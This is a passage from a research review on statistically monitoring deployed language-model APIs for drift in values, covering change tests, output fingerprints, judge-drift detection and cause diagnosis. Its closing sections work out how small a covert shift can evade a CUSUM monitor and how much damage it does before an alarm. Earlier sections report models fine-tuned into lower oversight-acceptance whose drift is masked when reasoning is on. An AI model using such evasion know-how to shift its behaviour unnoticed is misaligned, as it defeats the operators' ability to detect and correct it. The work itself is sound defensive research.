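In tests on altered open-weight models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best alternative that also used only text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. For a single step of fine-tuning, the method's AUC was 0.87. If the scores are normally distributed, a limit that gives one false alarm per 1,000 checks, or one every six weeks, would detect such a step in only 7% of checks. But a change that persists is tested again every hour, so the average wait would be about 15 hours if the checks were independent.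 A CUSUM chart should detect it faster. The log-probability paper suggests exploring CUSUM charts but does not test them.

The researchers also checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public record showing that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model in January 2026. Chauvin notes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that Together AI announced the switch, but software that used the old name would simply have started receiving the new model's answers.

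### Output fingerprints

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, compare short replies instead of single tokens. Every few hours, their Stability Monitor sends 800 requests based on a fixed set of prompts and converts each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. For each prompt it then calculates the *energy distance* between the new replies and the baseline replies:

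2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here X and X′ are two baseline replies, Y and Y′ are two new ones, and E is the average over all such pairs. The distance is zero if the replies have the same distribution on both dates. It grows when replies from different dates differ more than replies from the same date do. The monitor adds the distances over all prompts, finds a p-value by shuffling, and combines the p-values over time with the betting methods described earlier. It is therefore a sequential detector, and it already runs on commercial services.

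The researchers tested the monitor on models they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour. The first fingerprint after the change was enough to detect a switch of model family, a new version, different serving software or lower numerical precision. The monitor needed 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The researchers took only a few fingerprints before each change, so these tests provide little evidence about how often the monitor raises false alarms.

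The method doesn't need log probabilities or a search for border inputs, but each check takes more than 50 times as many requests as a border-input check. When the researchers monitored one open-weight model at several providers in November 2025, almost every fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while none from the model developer's own endpoint did.

### Why a change test cannot measure values

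In December 2025 the monitor raised an alarm about another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but there was no reason to think that the model's values had changed. A reply to "x" has no moral content, so an operator cannot infer from even a large difference in its log probabilities whether the model has become more tolerant of lying. Leshin and colleagues' vectors represent content, but they also shift when only the format or tone changes.

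Values can also change without triggering an alarm. A provider could route questions about suicide or politics to a new model while still sending the prompt "x" to the old one. A fault can also affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs that degraded up to 16% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. A fault that affects one request in six moves an average only a sixth as far as one that affects them all. The log-probability field study could also miss slow change, because it used a rolling baseline, comparing each day with the day before.

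### Kaplan's instrument

Kaplan measures *dispositions*, a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways. One set of 30 questions, on self-interest, tests whether the model declines resources, access or influence beyond what its task requires. A second set of 30, on oversight, tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions has six paraphrases, and the model answers every paraphrase twice, giving 360 answers per set. A third set has 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, without paraphrases.

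A judge model sorts each answer into a category, only one of which counts as aligned, and the result is the percentage of aligned answers. On self-interest, for example, a hedged answer counts as not aligned. These questions are close to moral verdicts because they are about what should be done, but most concern the model's own conduct rather than its advice to users.

Kaplan first checked the instrument on models that had not changed. In this *null test*, each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered the questions twice, so the two sets of answers should have differed only by chance. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases for self-interest, 1 for oversight and none for harmful requests. The self-interest result matches the expected rate of 5%, but with only 40 comparisons it is also consistent with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 1%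 to 17%.

The null test compared answers collected under the same conditions. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen model on different rented servers, its self-interest score varied by up to about three points. One 2.8-point gap shrank to 0.3 when Kaplan excluded answers that took no position, so part of the variation may come from how the judge handles confused replies. Because a provider can change servers at any time, variation between servers is a more worrying source of error for long-term monitoring than the chance variation in the null test.

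The *minimum detectable drift* is the smallest shift that a test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, because a measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and the true shift must be 0.84 standard errors above that for 80% of results to exceed the threshold. The table gives Kaplan's figures in percentage points for comparisons that found little or no drift. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, which always answers directly, and Qwen3.5-9B, which can be set to reason first.

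| Model and setting | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11–15 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 22–23 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 20–21 |

Self-interest scores are most precise for Qwen with reasoning on because about 95% of its answers are aligned, which leaves little room for variation. The aligned share is about 85% for Qwen with reasoning off and 63% for Llama.

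Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. By that rule, detecting a one-point shift in self-interest would take 200 to 300 questions with reasoning on, and between 1,300 and 3,500 in the other cases. A better judge model would help little, since the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

### Drift that disappears when the model reasons

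Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning both models on 6,000 medical questions with answers. In some versions all the answers were correct, and in others a set share were subtly harmful. Kaplan compared each version trained on harmful answers with the version trained only on correct ones, because fine-tuning can change behaviour even when the material is harmless. The table shows the change in the percentage of aligned answers on self-interest.

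| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's score with reasoning on fell by 1.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Kaplan's 90% interval ruled out a fall of more than about three points. The same weights scored 30 points lower when Kaplan switched reasoning off. On new medical questions, this model gave harmful advice in 2% of answers with reasoning and 42% without.

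Part of the difference could be a ceiling effect, because scores near 100% have little room to show differences between versions. Odds are less affected by the ceiling, and the gap remains when the results are expressed as odds. The odds of an aligned answer fell by roughly a quarter with reasoning on, which could be chance, and by about four-fifths with it off. Readings of the model's internal activations also showed that the training had affected the model. At a 75% harmful share, the power-seeking reading and the self-interest score with reasoning off had each moved 71% as far as they did when all the answers were harmful.

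A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run, allowing up to 256 tokens of reasoning reduced it from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence reduced it from 23 points to 15, though that effect was less certain. Kaplan found little sign that the model reached bad conclusions in its reasoning and then concealed them, since misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of cases. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers without it. Another is that reasoning restores the influence of the model's original safety training.

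### Which settings to monitor

If every user gets the model with reasoning on, a chart with reasoning on correctly shows that their answers have hardly changed. But the reasoning protects users only as long as the setting stays the same. An operator who later shortens the reasoning to save money could expose a 30-point shift that had been in the weights for months. The chart would signal only then, and the operator might blame the shorter reasoning rather than the earlier change to the weights.

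Monitoring with reasoning off as well would reveal the drift much earlier. At a 75% harmful share, the drift was 25 times as large with reasoning off, while the minimum detectable drift was only about two and a half times as large. If the true drift with reasoning on was 1.2 points, detecting it would take about a hundred times as many answers as detecting the drift with reasoning off. The two settings need separate baselines and charts.

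Some providers do not let operators switch off reasoning, as Facchini (2026) found with two recent Gemini models in *Auditing a Moving Target*. An operator limited to one setting should at least record how much reasoning the model was allowed and count the questions it fails to answer. The unmodified Qwen almost never ran out of tokens before answering. After fine-tuning on correct advice, it ran out at least once on 30% of questions, and after fine-tuning on harmful advice alone, on 40%. Counting these failures reveals a change without a judge model, but barely distinguishes harmful training from harmless. In the main runs, Kaplan discarded unfinished replies and asked again, which probably hid some of the drift.

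The exact figures may not apply to commercial models. Kaplan tested two small models on chat questions, induced the drift with LoRA, and in most cases trained only one version for each share of harmful training data. The finding about reasoning comes from Qwen alone. The study did not test updates by a provider or models that deliberately hide their behaviour. It also found no drift when 100 harmful exchanges preceded each question in the conversation, so the fine-tuning results may not apply to changes made through a prompt.

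### Value judgments in commercial models

Studies of commercial models have compared results from a few dates. Huang compared responses to moral dilemmas in June and August 2026. Facchini asked models whether to invest in a startup, and how much, while varying only the founder's name, gender, origin and university. One of the models was a dated version of GPT-4.1, which received the same 5,400 requests in September 2025 and September 2026. OpenAI served it under the same name both times.

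The nine effects that Facchini measured had changed when tested together (p = 0.005). The advantage for graduates of elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and an advantage of 0.30 for French names disappeared. But when the analysis treated the 36 founder names, rather than the individual requests, as independent, none of the nine changes was significant by itself after correction for multiple tests. The results are therefore fairly good evidence of a change, but weak evidence of which effects changed. The first year's records also lack the model name that the API returned, so the 2025 model can be identified only from the program that sent the requests.

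Facchini repeated the test five weeks later. GPT-4.1 and two other models showed no detectable change. In Claude Fable 5.1, the advantage for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, and that change did remain significant after the correction. In GPT-5.6 Sol, the advantage shifted even within one session, from 0.27 in the first half of a run to 0.42 in the second, which is another reason to collect a baseline over many days.

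### A cheap test that triggers a costly one

Chauvin and colleagues propose log-probability tracking as a first check, followed by closer investigation when it signals a change. An operator monitoring moral verdicts could run a change test every hour and test the model on the whole reference set only after an alarm.

Collecting verdicts only after a change alarm could greatly reduce the number needed. An operator who collects 1,000 verdicts a day collects 365,000 a year. If change alarms come at the rate found in the log-probability study, collecting 10,000 verdicts after each alarm would average fewer than 9,000 a year. With a precisely known baseline, 10,000 verdicts would reveal a rise from 10% to 11% "permissible" about nine times in ten at the 5% significance level. The change test also gives a date, so the operator can compare verdicts from before and after it instead of searching for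 the change point. Facchini, by contrast, can place the change in GPT-4.1 only somewhere within a year.

*Who Drifted* applies a similar economy to scoring. A cheap judge model scores every answer, and a more expensive one scores only a sample.

The drawback of the two-stage design is that the value test never runs if the change test misses the change. The change test could miss light LoRA training, routing by topic and slow drift. A scheduled value test would catch some of these changes, and at 10,000 verdicts a month it would still cost only a third as much as daily monitoring. The design also saves no money on an endpoint as unstable as DeepInfra's, where nearly every check would trigger the expensive value test, so the operator may as well monitor verdicts continuously there.

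### Sequential monitoring of moral verdicts is still untested

No published study appears to have run a sequential detector on a deployed model's moral verdicts, though several come close. Leshin and colleagues monitor deployed models sequentially but do not score values, and Richter and colleagues' sequential audit scored toxicity and translation. Xie presents the theory but no experiment of this kind. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) runs a CUSUM on a measure of unequal treatment between groups, but it uses 30 simulated observations per model and an artificial shift. Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, proposes alerts when a score called "ethical entropy" drifts past a threshold, and measures that score in stress tests.

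Kaplan's figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly such a detector could find a small shift. An operator could put the 30 self-interest questions to a model like Qwen every day with reasoning off, collect 360 answers, and run a CUSUM on the daily score. A minimum detectable drift of 6.5 points between two sets of answers implies a standard error of about 1.6 points for one day's score. With one false alarm every 500 days, the delay calculations given earlier put the average wait at about four days for a three-point shift and three weeks for a one-point shift. A single before-and-after comparison could not reliably detect either shift.

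The estimate assumes that an unchanged model's scores vary from day to day only by chance, which may not be true. Kaplan's scores varied by up to three points between servers, and GPT-5.6 Sol shifted within a single session. If moving a model to another server changed its score by three points for a week, the CUSUM would probably signal, as it would for a real change in values. Finding out how often this happens would take months of daily measurements on a model whose weights are known to be fixed, and nobody appears to have published such a series.

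## When an alarm sounds, how can one tell what changed?

An alarm means that the scores have moved further than they usually do by chance, but it does not identify the cause. An operator who misdiagnoses the cause may retrain a sound model when only the judge has changed, or leave a real shift in place by wrongly blaming the judge.

### Possible causes

| Possible cause | Observation that points to it |
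|---|---|
| Chance | New verdicts return to the baseline |
| The judge model | The judge now gives stored answers different scores |
| The mix of questions | The overall rate has changed, but the rate on each question has not |
| The monitor's own software | The text sent to the model differs from the text sent at baseline |
| The provider's serving software | The same weights and prompt give different verdicts on other servers |
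| An announced update | The date matches the provider's notice |
| Tampering | The weights or system prompt in use differ from the approved ones |

An alarm can have several causes at once. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three unrelated product changes made in March and April 2026. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms.

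The mix of questions is easy to check, by counting how often the program asked each one.

The monitor's own software can also cause a shift. Huang intercepted the requests that several command-line programs send to language models. By default, the Claude program sent each moral dilemma with descriptions of 30 tools and a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering. A later release changed the message format. An operator who monitors through such a program could set off an alarm by updating it. Calling the API directly and storing the exact text of every request avoids most of this risk.

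### Has the judge changed?

Rescoring a fixed set of stored answers can expose a change in the judge. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li uses this idea to build a second monitor that only a change in the judge can set off. Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside items that people have already scored, called anchors. At regular intervals, the program picks an anchor at random and has the current judge score it again.

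For each anchor, Li calculates the gap between the judge's score y and the human label h, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

g = (y − h + 1)/2

Let q be the average gap for the original judge. The monitor runs two e-processes (the betting measures of evidence described earlier) for each scoring criterion. One is multiplied by 1 + λ(g − q) and grows if the judge becomes more lenient. The other is multiplied by 1 + λ(q − g) and grows if the judge becomes stricter. With R criteria there are 2R e-processes, and the judge alarm sounds when any of them reaches 2R/α. This threshold keeps the probability of ever raising a false judge alarm at or below α.

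A rule combines the judge alarm with the main alarm, which sounds when the monitored system's scores fall:

- If neither alarm sounds, nothing has changed.
- If the judge alarm sounds, and does so no more than W items after any main alarm, the judge has changed.
- If the main alarm sounds and no judge alarm follows within W items, the system has changed.

The waiting period W is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the scores in the main monitor, whose alarm may sound first. When both alarms sound within that period, the rule attributes them to the judge, even if the system has also changed, because the main monitor's scores are no longer reliable.

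Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant answers, scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and on 1,498 summaries. Each simulated run had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors at every fifth item, and α was 10%.

In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised average scores by up to 0.07. The method identified a judge change in 60 of 60 runs on the assistant answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries. It never attributed the change to the system, but this is limited evidence of accuracy because the main monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge cannot set it off. Detection took about 500 items, or 100 rescored anchors. With only 50 anchors and one rescored every twenty items, the method identified the change in 4 of 60 runs.

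A stricter judging prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores and could make an unchanged system look worse. On the assistant answers, with a wait of W = 300 items, the method attributed the alarm to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The system had also deteriorated in half of the 120 runs, and Li counts "judge" as correct in those runs too. When only the judge had changed, the method was right in 57 of 60 runs. With a wait of 50 items, the total across all 120 runs fell from 110 to 91. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores further, the method attributed the alarm to the judge in all 120 runs with W = 300.

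Li also ran two older detectors on the same anchor scores. One was a z-test on a rolling window, repeated after every new score at the 5% level, which Li describes as the usual practice in industry. The other was the Page–Hinkley detector, which is related to the CUSUM, with its limit set to give false alarms on 10% of unchanged streams. The table shows the results for the assistant answers.

| Detector | False alarms, judge unchanged | Lenient judge detected | Stricter prompt detected |
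|---|---|---|---|
| Li's bets | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The first row shows 97% for the lenient judge instead of 60 out of 60, probably because two of the alarms came before the change. The Page–Hinkley detector raised an alarm for the lenient judge no more often than for an unchanged one, although it detected the change in 40% of runs on the summaries. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of this size might have done better.

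These experiments did not involve moral verdicts, and human labels for moral questions are less settled than ratings of helpfulness. Unsettled labels matter less for detecting a change in the judge, because the labels stay fixed and the average gap moves by exactly half as much as the judge's average score, whatever the labels are. An operator could replace them with the judge's own original scores and still detect the change. Disputed labels become a problem when the operator must decide whether the new judge is better than the old one.

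### Judges that change without moving the average

Li's anchors reveal a change in the judge's average score, but a judge can change in other ways. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score research proposals. On a pool of 220 proposals, the newer Gemma was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. The newer Mistral gave 93% of proposals one and the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each proposal.

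Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 scores on fixed examples, called anchors, before a new judge is used. The operator should reject a judge that no longer distinguishes good items from bad. If the judge ranks items differently, the operator can keep the old judge or use the new one to rescore everything. A simple adjustment of the scores is enough only if the average alone has moved. Anchors for moral verdicts should resemble the answers that the judge normally scores. On 48 anchors, half of them chosen as clearly sound or clearly flawed, the Gemma shift was 0.30 standard deviations, nearly three times as large as in the pool.

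Running an open-weight judge from stored weights removes the risk of a silent update, but it does not make the judge sensitive to small changes in meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested how judges respond to edited answers. On a scale where 1 is best, they scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit preserved the meaning, but only 0.319 for changing it when a small edit altered the meaning. A judge like that would look steady on the anchors and still miss many real changes in the model.

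### Retesting and dating the change

If the judge, the questions and the monitor's software are unchanged, the next step is to collect new verdicts before altering anything and to estimate the shift from those alone. The verdicts that triggered the alarm tend to overstate the shift because of regression to the mean. If the new verdicts match the baseline, the alarm was probably due to chance, but they would also match if the provider had already repaired a real fault.

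Once a retest confirms the shift, the operator can estimate when it began. The last point at which the CUSUM stood at zero gives a single best guess. To find out how far off that guess could be, the operator can use a method from Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, which works after an alarm from any detector. It checks each possible change point t in two ways:

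1. Do the verdicts just before t look as if the change had already happened?
2. Do the verdicts from t onwards look as if it had not happened yet?

Strong evidence for either rules out t, and the remaining points form the range. With a suitable threshold for "strong", the range contains the true change point at least 90% of the time, provided the alarm was not false. Saha and Ramdas prove that no method can drop this condition for a detector with a finite average run length. After a false alarm, the true change point lies in the future or does not exist, so no range of past dates can contain it, which is a good reason to retest first.

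In their simulations, the average of the data rose by one standard deviation. A CUSUM signalled after about 13 observations, and the range contained 9 to 12 possible change points on average. The width of the range should be roughly inversely proportional to the evidence per observation. At 1,000 verdicts a day, the range would be about a day wide if the share of "permissible" verdicts rose from 10% to 13%, and about ten days wide if it rose to 11%. An hourly change test that signalled during those ten days could narrow the range.

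### Finding which values moved

Identifying which values shifted takes more evidence than detecting that something did. Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that a detector monitoring all streams together can combine moderate evidence from many of them without identifying which have changed. Suppose approval has risen from 10% to 13% in each of 20 topics. A retest of 2,000 verdicts is easily enough to confirm the overall rise, but it includes only 100 verdicts per topic, so each topic's estimate has a standard error of three points, as large as the shift itself. With 2,000 verdicts per topic, or 40,000 in all, the operator would detect the rise in a given topic about nine times in ten, using a threshold adjusted for 20 comparisons. At an unadjusted 5% threshold, the operator would have a 64% chance of flagging at least one topic even if none had changed.

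An operator who monitors only the overall score may never get an alarm to investigate. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell mildly on only one criterion (helpfulness) and in only one topic (creative writing). An expensive judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers, and a cheap judge that could not detect the decline scored them all. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected the decline. Separate monitors for each topic detected it in half of the runs when the expensive judge scored 20% of the answers, and in nearly three-quarters when it scored 30%.

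Knowing which topics shifted helps narrow down the cause. A new routing rule or an added sentence in the system prompt could easily affect only one subject, whereas lower numerical precision would more likely affect many. These are expectations about typical causes, and a particular case may differ.

### Checking the records and the original model

The operator can now compare the estimated date range with the record of authorised changes. A match is weaker evidence when the record contains more changes. If a provider makes 100 changes a year at random times, a one-day range has a 24% chance of containing at least one of them by coincidence. For a ten-day range, the chance is about 94%, so a match is almost worthless as evidence. Finding no match is more informative when the range is long, but it has several possible explanations. Someone may have made an unauthorised change or forgotten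 to record an authorised one, or the cause may be something the record does not cover, such as a hardware fault.

When the date of a change doesn't identify its cause, an experiment can narrow it down. If the operator has a stored copy of the original model, with its system prompt and settings, it can put the same questions to that copy and the deployed one on the same day and have the same judge score the answers. If the stored copy still gives its baseline verdicts, the cause is something that differs between the two versions. If the stored copy appears to have shifted as well, the cause is something they share, such as the judge or the servers. Both versions should run on the same servers, since a change of server alone moved Kaplan's scores.

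When only the current version has shifted, the operator can swap one component at a time, running the original weights with the current system prompt and then the current weights with the original prompt. The results show whether the shift comes from the weights, the prompt, or only the two together. This is the most direct evidence of cause available, but it requires the operator to have saved everything when it accepted the model.

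### What an outside auditor cannot do

An auditor with only API access can keep the questions, the judge and the text of the requests fixed, and can measure and date a shift. Without the provider's records, however, the auditor cannot find out which weights, prompt or router produced an answer. The auditor also cannot rerun the original version of a closed model after the provider has replaced it. Zhang and Yang caution that even a dated API version does not guarantee frozen weights.

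Huang's study of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how much an outsider can learn about what changed. Besides the change in option-order bias described earlier, Huang found that the model had stopped reasoning at its low-effort setting. It reasoned in 59% of repeated trials in June and in none in August. That suggests a change in how the service controls when the model reasons, but Huang found no notice of one.

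Access to the records does not guarantee a quick answer either. Anthropic said that its evaluations failed to capture the degradation caused by the 2025 infrastructure bugs mentioned earlier (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also said that its privacy practices made the faults harder to investigate. Engineers with limited access to users' conversations have less to examine when those users complain.

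An auditor's report should therefore stay close to the measurements. It might state that approval on questions about honesty rose by two to four points between 3 and 5 March, and that the auditor's questions, judge and software did not change. It could then list the records needed to identify the cause.

### Why the verdicts cannot show intent

Statisticians have studied how to detect a change and identify its type at the same time. *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum* (2022) describes the task as choosing from a list of possible new distributions while limiting both false alarms and wrong choices. According to *An Asymptotic Theory of Joint Sequential Changepoint Detection and Identification* (2021), Nikiforov proposed a CUSUM for several alternatives in 1995 and showed that it is close to the best possible when both kinds of error are rare. *Bayesian sequential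 change diagnosis* (2007) instead assigns separate penalties to delay, false alarms and wrong choices. These methods can distinguish the listed causes only if the causes produce different distributions.

Tampering and an authorised change can produce the same shift in a model's verdicts. Suppose an employee secretly adds a sentence to the system prompt that makes the model more tolerant of lying. If a manager had approved the same sentence, the model would have received the same text and its verdicts would have had the same distribution. Every verdict is therefore equally probable under both explanations, and the likelihood ratio between them is 1. An investigator who believed beforehand that one in twenty such shifts was tampering would have no reason to change that estimate, even after seeing a million verdicts.

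Other evidence can change the estimate. Access logs may show who made the edit and whether it went through review, and messages or interviews may show why. Proof that an edit was unauthorised does not establish a motive, since an engineer might skip review to fix an urgent fault.

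## How much can an adversary change without an alarm?

An adversary who knows the average run length γ can choose a shift so small that the alarm comes very late. The harm the shift can do before an alarm still has a calculable limit if it affects the monitored verdicts, but has no limit if it affects only verdicts that the operator never sees.

### A shift that shrinks as γ grows

Lorden's formula keeps the shift fixed while γ grows, and the delay then grows only with ln γ. In their 2025 paper on continuous observation, Ramtin and colleagues instead let the adversary choose the shift after learning γ. Let μ be the size of the shift in standard deviations of one verdict. As γ grows, there are three possibilities:

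- If μ shrinks more slowly than 1/√γ, the delay is about (2/μ²) ln(γμ²), which is still far shorter than γ.
- If μ shrinks in proportion to 1/√γ, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ.
- If μ shrinks faster than 1/√γ, the delay approaches γ, so a changed model sets off the alarm hardly any sooner than an unchanged one.

Ramtin and colleagues call the adversary covert when the delay grows in proportion to γ, as it does in the last two cases. The square root arises because a shift adds nμ to the total over n verdicts, while chance typically moves the total by √n. The shift therefore stands out only after about 1/μ² verdicts. If that is as long as the usual wait for a false alarm, the detector is of little use.

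Raising γ tenfold barely lengthens the detection delay for a fixed three-point shift, but it makes the delay ten times longer when the adversary adjusts to the new γ.

The 2026 paper by Ramtin and colleagues extends the result to observations that arrive one at a time. The adversary is covert if γ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays bounded as γ grows. The proof requires that no single observation carries much evidence when the shift is small. This holds when observations have a limited number of possible values, such as yes/no verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10.

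### The most harm before an alarm

Ramtin and colleagues define the damage as the size of the shift multiplied by the detection delay. For yes/no verdicts, this gives the net number of altered verdicts before the alarm. A large shift alters many verdicts a day but soon triggers an alarm, while a minute shift lasts for years but alters very few. The worst case lies in between, and the Brownian formulas from the section on delay give its size. Solving the run-length formula for μ gives

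μ = √(2(e^h − h − 1)/γ)

and multiplying by the delay gives

damage = √(2γ) × (e^(−h) + h − 1) / √(e^h − h − 1)

where h is the control limit. The fraction is largest when h is about 2.15, where it equals 0.543. The damage can therefore reach about 0.77√γ standard deviations, with a shift of 3.3/√γ and a delay of 0.23γ. The papers prove that the worst damage grows with √γ, and the constant 0.77 comes from maximising their formula.

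Suppose γ, the average number of monitored verdicts between false alarms, is one million, and 10% of verdicts are "permissible" at baseline. The standard deviation of one verdict is √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.3, so the worst shift is 0.3 × 3.3/1,000, or about 0.1 percentage points. It goes undetected for an average of 233,000 monitored verdicts and alters about 230 of them. At 1,000 monitored verdicts a day, the operator gets one false alarm every 2.7 years on average, and the shift goes undetected for an average of 233 days.

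If the model gives users ten million verdicts a day, the operator monitors one for every 10,000 of them. About 2.3 million of the users' verdicts change in the 233 days before the alarm, assuming they shift as much as the monitored ones. That is only one in every thousand verdicts given in that time, but the operator cannot guarantee a lower figure with these monitor settings.

The total depends on how harm grows with the size of the shift. In the calculation above, a shift of 0.2 points does twice as much harm per verdict as a shift of 0.1. But if people mostly disregard slight changes in advice, small shifts may do disproportionately little harm. For example, if the harm per verdict grows as the shift raised to the power 1.5, a general result in the 2026 paper implies that the worst total grows only as the fourth root of γ.

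### Tuning the detector to limit the damage

The figure of 230 altered verdicts is for a CUSUM tuned to the shift the adversary chose. The operator has to choose the tuning first, and a poor choice lets the adversary alter many more verdicts. The table shows the average number of altered verdicts in the monitored sample before an alarm, with γ = 1,000,000 for every detector. The figures are approximations of the same kind as before.

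| Rise in the share of "permissible" verdicts | CUSUM tuned to that rise | CUSUM tuned to 3 points | CUSUM tuned to 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 48 | 48 | 200 |
| 1 point | 98 | 220 | 200 |
| 0.25 points | 190 | 820 | 220 |
| 0.1 points | 230 | 630 | 230 |
| 0.01 points | 81 | 95 | 82 |

A CUSUM tuned to a three-point rise works best if the rise is three points. But an adversary who chose a quarter of a point could alter more than 800 monitored verdicts before an alarm, or eight million verdicts given to users. Tuning to 0.1 points limits the number of altered monitored verdicts to about 230, whatever constant shift the adversary chooses. No detector with the same γ can guarantee a lower maximum, because the CUSUM already has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a rise of 0.1 points.

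But this tuning slows detection of larger shifts. A three-point rise takes 6,600 verdicts to detect instead of 1,600. An operator can avoid most of that delay by running both CUSUMs, each with γ = 2,000,000 so that together they give no more false alarms than before. A three-point rise then alters about 53 monitored verdicts before the alarm, and no small shift alters more than about 330.

These figures apply to a shift that stays the same size once it begins, the case Ramtin and colleagues analyse. If the shift grows slowly, the choice of baseline also matters, because a rolling baseline can absorb the change.

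### More samples or more false alarms

Let N be the number of verdicts that users receive each day, f the number of monitored verdicts for each of those, and T the number of days between false alarms. Then γ = fNT. The worst damage in the monitored sample is 0.77σ√γ, where σ is the standard deviation of one verdict. Dividing by f gives the number of users' verdicts that change before an alarm:

0.77σ√(NT/f)

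If T is fixed, quadrupling the sampling rate therefore halves the undetected harm. The table applies the formula to ten million user verdicts a day, with one false alarm every 1,000 days.

| Monitored verdicts a day | γ | Worst shift, in points | Users' verdicts altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.10 | 2.3 million |
| 4,000 | 4 million | 0.05 | 1.2 million |
| 16,000 | 16 million | 0.025 | 580,000 |

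The average time before the alarm is 233 days in every row, because it is always 23% of the time between false alarms. Extra sampling reduces the harm by forcing the adversary to make a smaller change, but never eliminates it. Even with one monitored verdict for every verdict given to a user, about 23,000 verdicts would change before the alarm.

The operator can also lower the control limits and accept more false alarms. With 1,000 monitored verdicts a day and a false alarm every 100 days instead of every 1,000, the worst harm falls from 2.3 million altered verdicts to about 730,000, and the average delay falls to 23 days. Lowering the limits therefore helps much more here than against a fixed three-point shift.

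The best γ is therefore lower when the operator expects an adversary. For a three-point shift about once a year, the earlier calculation gave a best γ of 3.4 million, counting a false alarm as being as bad as 60 altered verdicts in the monitored sample. If an adversary instead alters the model once a year and chooses the worst shift each time, the same weighting gives a best γ of about 330,000, or one false alarm every eleven months.

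### Detectors judged by damage

Control engineers already compare detectors by how much damage an attacker can do without triggering an alarm. These detectors compare sensor readings from a water plant or power grid with a model of how the system should behave. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who knows the detector and always avoids triggering it, then measures how much damage that attacker can do at a given rate of false alarms. By this standard, one detector is better than another if it allows less damage with the same average time between false alarms.

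Most of the detectors that Urbina and colleagues reviewed tested each reading separately, as a Shewhart chart tests each batch. In their experiments, detectors that accumulate evidence across readings, such as the CUSUM, limited the damage better. In one test at a small water-treatment plant, both kinds had a false-alarm probability of 1%, but only the one that accumulates evidence detected a tampered pump.

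In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) compared the damage bounds of a CUSUM and a chi-squared test, which raises an alarm when a single set of readings is too far from the prediction. By their formula, the chi-squared test's bound for a system with two sensors is 1.5 times the CUSUM's at a false-alarm rate of 10%, 2.1 times at 1%, and 3.7 times at one per million observations. They report a ratio of at least 2 for all rates from 1% to 10%, but this seems to leave out a square root. In a simulated chemical reactor with a less sensitive CUSUM, the ratio was 1.28.

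The attackers in these studies control every sensor reading exactly, so they can avoid an alarm indefinitely. Someone who edits a model's system prompt can change only the probability of each verdict, so chance eventually produces an alarm. Murguia and Ruths also note that an attacker needs to know the CUSUM's current value to be sure of staying below its limit. An operator therefore has a reason to keep that value private even after publishing the method.

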